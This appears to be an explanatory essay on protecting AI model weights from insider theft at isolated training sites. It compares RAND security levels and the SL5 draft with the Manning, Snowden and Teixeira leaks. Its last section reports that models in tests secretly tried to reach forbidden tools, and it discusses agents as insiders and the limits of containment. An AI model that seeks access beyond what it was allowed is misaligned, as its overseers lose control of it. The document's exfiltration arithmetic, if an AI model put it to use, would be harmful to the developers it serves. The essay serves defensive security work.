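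The number of known leaks therefore understates the problem, especially for quiet thieves. Suppose one public leaker and one quiet thief start each year, and investigators find the leaker after one year and the thief after ten. They would eventually catch one of each a year, but at any given time one leaker and ten thieves would be at work. People who are never caught aren't counted at all. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that theft is rare, though this doesn't show how many undiscovered thefts there have been, or that there have been any at a particular site.

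Known leaks of model weights have the same bias. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, and cited news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks became known because the files appeared on the public internet. A government that bought a stolen model could run it secretly on its own machines.

Insiders may also find it hard to tell whether they are leaking or spying. Nevo said that recruiters often invent a story that fits what a person already believes. They might tell an employee who wants AI to be open to all that the weights will go to a group that shares this aim, or tell one who fears AI that a leak will slow the industry down. A recruiter can also start with small favours and later use them as blackmail, or threaten the employee's family. An AI researcher with motives much like Manning's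 might therefore unknowingly work for a foreign state, and the public would never see the result.

### What the leaks prove about isolation

According to a talk announced by SoCal Linux Expo (2026), air-gapped networks are rarely as isolated as people assume. They still need software updates, data transfers, monitoring and human staff, and each of these reopens a path into or out of the network. Nevo applied the point to AI, where training data has to come in and the finished model has to go out.

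An AI site is harder to protect than SIPRNet in one respect. Unless the developer plans to run its model only inside the site, somebody must eventually move the full weights out, whereas nobody had an official reason to carry every diplomatic cable out of Manning's SCIF. The site therefore needs an approved route that can carry 2 terabytes, and an insider who controls that route could use it to steal the weights without having to find a gap in the site's security.

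The history of the reforms also supports the sceptics. The Defense Department disabled most disc writers after Manning, yet Snowden apparently used thumb drives, and Teixeira later used a printer. Williams could still use a portable hard drive more than a decade after Manning's arrest. Organisations could have closed each of these routes, but they kept leaving one open.

Edher instead objects that a true air gap is impractical for a company whose researchers work remotely, so Anthropic restricts the flow of data out of its systems. This objection does not depend on what Manning, Snowden or Teixeira did, and it is weaker for a site where everyone who handles the model works in the building. Anthropic presented its 2025 security measures, which include approval by two people, as protection against attackers other than states, so those measures are not evidence that a connected site can resist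 a foreign intelligence service.

Other evidence favours isolation. The House Intelligence Committee and the Department of the Air Force Inspector General both blamed how people ran the networks, and neither treated isolation as the mistake. Nevo said an air gap was better than an internet connection, although "definitely not impenetrable".

Isolation helps mainly by narrowing the list of suspects, most of whom are then people the developer can name and interview rather than unknown hackers anywhere in the world. A site with 500 users keeps most of this advantage, much of which is lost on a network with half a million.

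A developer who spent about six years working on an air-gapped network in the Israeli military also thinks such work is feasible, and has argued that AI companies should use air-gapped networks to protect their methods as well as their weights. The developer says colleagues kept the network's secrets because they understood why secrecy mattered, and that the work was annoying but manageable. Critics reply that isolation will become a greater disadvantage as outside AI tools become more useful, though an AI company could run its own models inside the network.

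The military example is encouraging evidence that people can do their daily work on an isolated network, but weaker evidence that the network keeps secrets. A developer on the network would hear about a colleague who leaked to a newspaper, but probably not about one who was quietly selling secrets. Armies can also imprison people who disclose classified information, while an AI company's researchers often leave for competitors and take what they remember with them.

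On balance, the case for isolation is strong for protecting model weights. They have to leave on a physical device or through an approved transfer, and a small site can control both much more tightly than the Army or the NSA did. The case is much weaker for protecting methods, because someone who understands a method can leave with it in their head.

Even for weights, the comparison assumes that a developer would close gaps that the government left open. US commanders in Iraq allowed writable discs because they wanted speed, and competing AI companies have a similar incentive. Nevo described machine-learning software as "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software, and blamed this partly on the rush to market.

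## Controls on insiders at an isolated AI training site

Disconnecting a training site from the internet closes one route for stealing data. Insiders can still take data out on drives, on printouts, in photographs, in their own memories or through the site's approved transfers, and no single control covers all of these routes. The fullest public list of controls comes from a 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

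### RAND's security levels and their successors

RAND described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop and each including the measures of the levels below it. Level 3 is the first to cover insiders. RAND counted them among the biggest remaining risks at level 2, which amounts to good ordinary security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
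|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Caps on who can read or copy weights; two approvals for changes to sensitive code; background checks |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones or drives near the weights; logs that nobody can edit |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; nobody works alone; several people review whatever leaves |

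In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable. Its experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but were divided over levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures likely to slow research were the most controversial.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has since begun to turn level 5 into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach the level by 2028 or 2029. Against insiders, it goes further than RAND by protecting research secrets as well as weights, and by assigning every job to one of five sensitivity levels, which determine how closely the company vets and monitors the person who holds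 it.

Other work is at an early stage. For a July workshop, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), scheduled talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the level 5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that a draft NIST guide lists insiders among the threats to such centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also includes "sophisticated insider threats" in its threat model. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a five-part national programme that includes personnel security. None of these documents binds a private developer.

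### Fewer people able to read the weights

RAND's level 3 allows at most 100 people to run their own programs on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them. Everyone else has to use a restricted interface, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.

The interface needs careful design because a function that looks harmless can expose all of a model's weights. RAND's example is a function that returns one weight when given its position. A script that called it a million times a second would read all the weights of a trillion-parameter model in less than 12 days.

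Similar limits on what each person could read would have stopped most of Teixeira's leak. They would have kept Manning from cables about countries she didn't cover, but not from the Iraq war reports she analysed every day. They would have closed many of the shared pages to Snowden, though he might still have reached some of them with his administrator's privileges.

The caps do not guard against the people who keep their access, and they do little to protect training methods, which far more staff have to know. A developer could divide the methods among teams so that nobody knows them all. But researchers improve a model partly by combining ideas from different teams, and Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, warned in a talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US insider programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

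Restricting access to the weights also makes research harder. Popular software for debugging, and for studying how a model works internally, needs full access to them, so it would not meet RAND's rules for restricted interfaces. The level 5 draft keeps the weights in enclaves, separate parts of the isolated network where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. A researcher used to changing a line and running the code again a minute later would have to wait for approval. To limit the delay, the draft lets people try unreviewed code on confined machines outside the enclaves.

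Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces make a low cap easier to work under, because researchers can do useful work through them without counting towards it.

### Administration without access to the contents

Encryption can stop an administrator from reading files, but a model's weights have to be decrypted while it runs. Confidential computing tries to solve this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. An administrator can still restart the computer, replace its parts or move its files, but sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for full-scale use on AI chips.

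As of March 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended partly on the host computer's main processor, and commercial designs did not try to resist physical attacks. These designs also could not stop an insider from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

This kind of separation would have hindered Snowden most when he used his administrator privileges, for example to search colleagues' personal drives. It would not have stopped him from opening pages available to any cleared user. For Teixeira, an account with narrower access would have been enough. The control would not have affected Manning, who could read the data but was not an administrator.

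Somebody still has to approve the code that handles the readable weights, and that person becomes the new privileged user. Repairs also become harder, since an administrator who can't see the data may struggle to work out why a training run failed. At level 5, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault. It would also allow no backup way to recover data if the key were lost, so a developer could lose a very expensive checkpoint.

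### Two-person control of transfers

At level 3, several people have to approve each new copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. At level 5, several people review anything that leaves the isolated network, including paper, and nobody works on the system alone.

A signature on a form is easy to forge or skip, so the level 5 draft suggests enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key between two people. An insider acting alone could copy an encrypted file but, with only half the key, could not read it. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest sensitivity level. NIST guidance reprinted in the draft also advises rotating the duty so that the same pair do not always approve each other's work.

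This control would have hindered Snowden more than any other, and it would have hindered Manning too if her partner had questioned the disc. A rule limited to drives and discs would not have covered Teixeira's printouts, but RAND's broader rule about everything that leaves would have.

Comparing a transfer's size with the request would expose an insider who added the whole model, but not one who hid 3 gigabytes of weights in a transfer of the expected size. That insider would need about 167 transfers to remove a copy of the model reduced to 500 gigabytes. Two people working together could still defeat the rule.

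The hidden cost is staff. The draft requires two authorised people in the most protected areas at all times, with the highest sensitivity level for anyone who enters unescorted. To keep two people in one room around the clock takes

2 × 168 hours = 336 working hours a week,

or at least nine full-time employees before holidays and illness. Visiting engineers need an escort as well. A two-person rule therefore pushes up the number of highly trusted staff, while the caps on access push it down. The developer can ease the conflict by letting some of these people into the room without giving them accounts that can read the weights.

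### Blocked ports and searches for devices

RAND's Level 3 rules require ports to be disabled in software for unapproved devices. Level 4 requires removing the ports or filling them with epoxy resin, and taking out cameras, speakers and wireless parts. Level 5 adds a close inspection of every device, for example once a week, to look for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics.

Blocking ports and drives would have stopped Manning's and Snowden's methods but not Teixeira's, because he carried out printouts. A bag search might have found them, but an electronic detector would have missed them.

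Searches at the door have become harder as storage has shrunk. A memory card that can hold 2 terabytes is about the size of a fingernail, and a detector sensitive enough to find one would also react to coins and belt buckles. RAND warned that it may become more difficult to ensure that people carry no digital technology. The level 5 draft requires a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance and exit, which stop one person from slipping through behind another but do not detect what people have in their pockets. Blocked ports therefore have to be the main defense against drives, and searches are mainly useful against phones and paper.

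Researchers could leave their phones outside with little inconvenience. A ban on outside devices would be harder on repair engineers, who often bring laptops with diagnostic software, but the site could buy its own diagnostic equipment and keep it inside. Any exception to the ban should expire on a set date and be recorded in a central list, since the Defense Department lost count of the exceptions it had made to its ban on flash drives.

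### Limits on outgoing data

A network link that carries little data makes the size of the weights an obstacle to theft again. At level 3, RAND suggests letting researchers run any program on the weights as long as the results leave slowly. For example, at most 50 accounts could each send out up to 1 gigabyte a month. At level 4, hardware enforces a limit, such as 5% of the weights' size per year. At level 5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any route, apart from approved removal of the weights in a tamper-resistant device.

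The table below gives the limits for the earlier example of a 2-terabyte model. The last two columns assume that the thief fills the whole allowance with stolen data.

| Allowance | Time to remove the full weights | Time to remove a reduced copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher's quota, 1 gigabyte a month | 167 years | 42 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (100 gigabytes) | 20 years | 5 years |
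| 50 gigabytes a month | 3 years 4 months | 10 months |

RAND advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, a thief would need only 200 gigabytes, which could leave the site in four months under the level 5 allowance. A fixed limit therefore protects a very large model better than a small one.

These limits would not have hindered any of the three leakers. Manning's cables, once compressed, would have fitted into one researcher's monthly quota, and the compressed text of everything Snowden allegedly took would have fitted into a month's allowance at level 5.

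Some of RAND's experts called output limits incredibly useful and saw little harm to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very damaging. The harm to legitimate work depends on where people do it. Researchers inside the site can look at large results without sending them out, but a developer that trains one model across several sites has to move huge amounts of data between them. The level 5 draft would send anything above the limit on encrypted drives, and says this might make such training impossible. Couriers would also be carrying drives full of valuable data.

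### Printers and discarded drives

RAND says little about printing beyond shredding work papers and, at level 5, reviewing documents that leave. Teixeira's case suggests also reviewing print records weekly, which his unit did not do, and putting the site's few printers in a staffed room. Neither measure would have affected Manning or Snowden, who took far too much data to print.

Researchers mostly read on screen, so limits on printing would inconvenience them little. Someone can still write a method down by hand, but a buyer would find a photographed notebook less convincing than an original document with its tables intact.

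Failed storage drives are a larger risk at an AI site than they were in the three leak cases, where none of the leakers is known to have used one. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* asks for secure storage, chain-of-custody records (who has held each item and when) and destruction of old hardware. The custody record has to begin before the drive leaves its rack, because otherwise a technician could pocket a healthy drive and hand in a broken one. A second person can compare the drive's serial number with the machine's own inventory, then watch the drive go through the shredder.

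Destroying failed drives costs money and may mean giving up a manufacturer's replacement offer, but it has almost no effect on research. If the site also encrypts its drives and stores the keys elsewhere, a stolen drive is useless by itself. A record of where ordinary discs were kept would have shown that Manning's backup disc left the SCIF for a night.

### Monitoring what people do

A site can require a work order for every large copy and have a program flag copies without one, to distinguish theft from an administrator's ordinary work. Checking searches against assigned work in the same way might have exposed Snowden's searches of personal drives and Teixeira's searches for intelligence. Almost any monitoring system should have flagged Manning's 149,000 connections in a day.

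Logs need protection from administrators. At level 4, RAND recommends sending them over a one-way link to a separate isolated network, where nobody on the main system could edit them. Joshua Schulte, a CIA developer, deleted logs to hide his theft, which this setup would have made much harder.

Camera footage and entry records also have to be kept long enough to cover the leak when the leaker is identified. RAND's baseline guide recommends 90 days. Under that rule, the records available when Manning was identified would have gone back only to 24 February 2010, after the war reports had been taken out. For Teixeira, they would have gone back to 12 January 2023, almost a year after his first posts. Door records take up so little space that a site could keep them for years, even if it deleted the video.

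Another option is a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open. It should produce far fewer false alarms than a general search for unusual behaviour. Snowden, who copied whatever he could find, might well have opened one. RAND included decoys at level 3 but noted that many experts think they don't work. A careful thief who knows where the real weights are would avoid the decoy.

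Monitoring staff can also do harm. The NIST guidance in the level 5 draft says that personnel records are useful because conflicts with colleagues and lasting resentment sometimes precede insider crimes. It also warns of serious privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to be involved. A researcher who suspects that an argument with a manager will lead to an investigation may stop arguing, and an AI developer needs people to object when a result looks wrong.

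### Vetting and reports about colleagues

At level 3, RAND recommends that a developer check the background of every employee and screen those with access to the weights every six months. The level 5 draft would repeat checks less often, from every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs to every 13 months for the most sensitive, but would add a new check whenever monitoring raises a concern. All staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's questionnaire for clearance applicants. For the two most sensitive levels of job, investigators would also interview the person and their referees.

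Fuller background checks might have uncovered the CIA's doubts about Snowden, and a warning to Teixeira's unit might have led it to watch him more closely. Vetting can keep out some unsuitable people, but it does little to stop someone who later changes their mind or needs money.

Colleagues can report recent changes in a person's behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study which found that in almost 40% of cases of convicted employees who had taken data, people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. Members of Teixeira's unit noticed such behaviour four times, but their reports went no further than his supervisors. Reports therefore have to go to a security officer who does not answer to the suspect's supervisors. RAND adds that staff should know how to report a senior official outside the organisation, for example to the FBI.

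The first response to a report also matters, because people in Teixeira's unit feared an overreaction. Staff should be more willing to report if they know that the usual result is a conversation and a temporary limit on access. Some reports may also come from grudges or prejudice, especially against foreign-born staff, so the officer should ask what the person did and ignore reports about who the person is.

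The table summarises how far each control would probably have hindered the three removals.

| Control | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira | Main cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people able to read the material | Partly: cables, not Iraq war reports | Partly | Strongly | Slower experiments and debugging |
| Administration without access to contents | No | Partly: colleagues' drives | Strongly | Harder repairs; special chips |
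| Two-person control of transfers | Strongly, if the second person asked questions | Strongly | Only if it covered paper | Waiting; more trusted staff |
| Blocked ports and device searches | Strongly | Strongly | Only a search for paper | Awkward repairs |
| Limits on outgoing data | No | No | No | Severe for training across several sites |
| Control of printing | No | No | Strongly | Small |
| Records of discs and discarded drives | Partly | Little | No | Small |
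| Activity monitoring | Partly | Only with a record of assigned work | Strongly | Loss of privacy and trust |
| Vetting | Little | Little | Partly | Slower hiring |
| Reports outside the chain of command | Strongly, if made in 2009 | Little | Strongly | Risk of unfair accusations |

Output limits are among the best protections for weights. They look useless in the table because all three leakers took documents and none used a network link. A developer that relied only on the lessons of these leaks would therefore spend too little on output limits.

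### What companies and the White House have promised

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave her personal impression that most leading AI developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3, and that some were well below that. If she is right, many companies had barely reached the level at which RAND's protection against insiders begins.

Anthropic limits outgoing data and requires approval by two people, and it has also set out which insiders its controls cover. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments, the company promised controls on employees without access to the systems that process the model weights. It treated employees who had such access, or could request it, as outside the scope of the security standard it was then introducing. An administrator in Snowden's position would have been among those excluded.

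Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the level 5 draft. According to the draft, being listed as a contributor does not imply agreement with all of it, so their help suggests interest but does not amount to a commitment to implement it.

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

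Those standards appear not to cover human insiders. Mascellino describes controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that are meant to keep models from breaking into other systems. The reported commitments do not mention vetting employees, limiting access to weights or requiring two people for a transfer. A company could add such rules and an auditor could ask about them, but the accord as reported requires neither. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

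### What a company lacks compared with the government

A government investigator can search police and intelligence records that a company cannot see. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the best feasible private substitute for clearances, but doubt it is good enough against a foreign state. They suggest companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. US law also bars most private employers from giving job applicants a polygraph test, although Snowden's results suggest the test would add little protection.

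Secrecy law is a bigger difference, as Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year shows. The level 5 draft would have people in the most sensitive jobs accept restrictions that apply after they leave. But many AI developers are based in California, where courts will not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

Clearances normally go only to US citizens, but a private employer generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at AI companies were not US citizens, that some might be irreplaceable, and that government clearances were too slow for the industry. She favoured new checks that would admit anyone able to pass them. A citizenship requirement would not have stopped Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, who were all Americans. But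 a foreign government may find it easier to threaten an employee whose family lives under its control, so a developer has reason to offer such staff help and a confidential way to report pressure.

A company has some advantages over the military. It can suspend an employee's access in minutes and move the person to other work, while Teixeira's commanders had to coordinate discipline with a squadron in another state. It can design a new site around its controls, whereas the Defense Department had to alter hundreds of thousands of existing machines. No outside agency can insist that the company connect 2,000 more locations to its network.

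A developer could easily lose the last advantage. The level 5 draft allows its isolated network to reach several sites, including offices in places such as San Francisco, because few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. Each office needs the same guards, doors and searches, or the developer would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake made with SIPRNet.

### Lawful channels for staff with safety concerns

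A researcher who thinks an employer is doing something dangerous needs a different way to report it from one who suspects a colleague. The usual argument for providing one is that people who get a fair hearing have less reason to go to a newspaper. A recent case gives this some support. According to Duball, *The New York Times*, which had seen company e-mails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of the models was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report does not show who supplied the e-mails or why, but internal complaints evidently did not settle the matter.

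Two US laws give AI staff some protection when they report concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 prohibits retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to their managers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither law protects an employee who publishes a company's secrets because a lawful project seems reckless.

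Isolation also makes it harder for an employee to show evidence to a regulator, because anyone who carries it out of the site will look like a thief. The developer could solve this by letting an outside auditor or official read the documents on site. The channel for complaints must also be separate from the monitored network, because a complaint typed into a logged computer is not anonymous.

Better complaint channels probably would not have changed the three cases. Manning wanted the public to debate the wars, and a confidential complaint would not have started a debate. Snowden is the most likely exception, because contractors who complained had weak protection. But he objected to programmes that senior officials had approved, so he might have leaked the files even if someone had listened politely to his complaint. Teixeira's messages from the time do not suggest that he was looking for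 someone to complain to. Someone who steals for money, as Peter Williams did, would ignore such a channel.

A channel for reporting concerns is worth having mainly because staff are sometimes right. An engineer who reports an unlocked rack or a rushed security test gives the developer a chance to fix the problem, whether or not that engineer would have leaked anything.

### AI agents with administrator rights

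Developers increasingly give administrative work to AI agents, which then have the kind of access Snowden had. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most US insider rules define an insider as a person, so existing programmes may not cover AI agents. In tests, models have secretly tried to gain access to tools that were off limits. The memo recommends testing each model in the role it will fill, monitoring it continuously and deciding in advance which behaviour would end its access. The level 5 draft also counts a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as an insider threat, but does not yet include measures specific to such models. Some of the controls above are easy to apply to agents. For example, a site can give an agent permission for a single task and withdraw it minutes later, which would be tiresome for a human employee. Under two-person control, both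 approvals should come from people, because two copies of the same model may share the same fault. Thiergart said that no containment system could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that a strong one could give people time to find something better.
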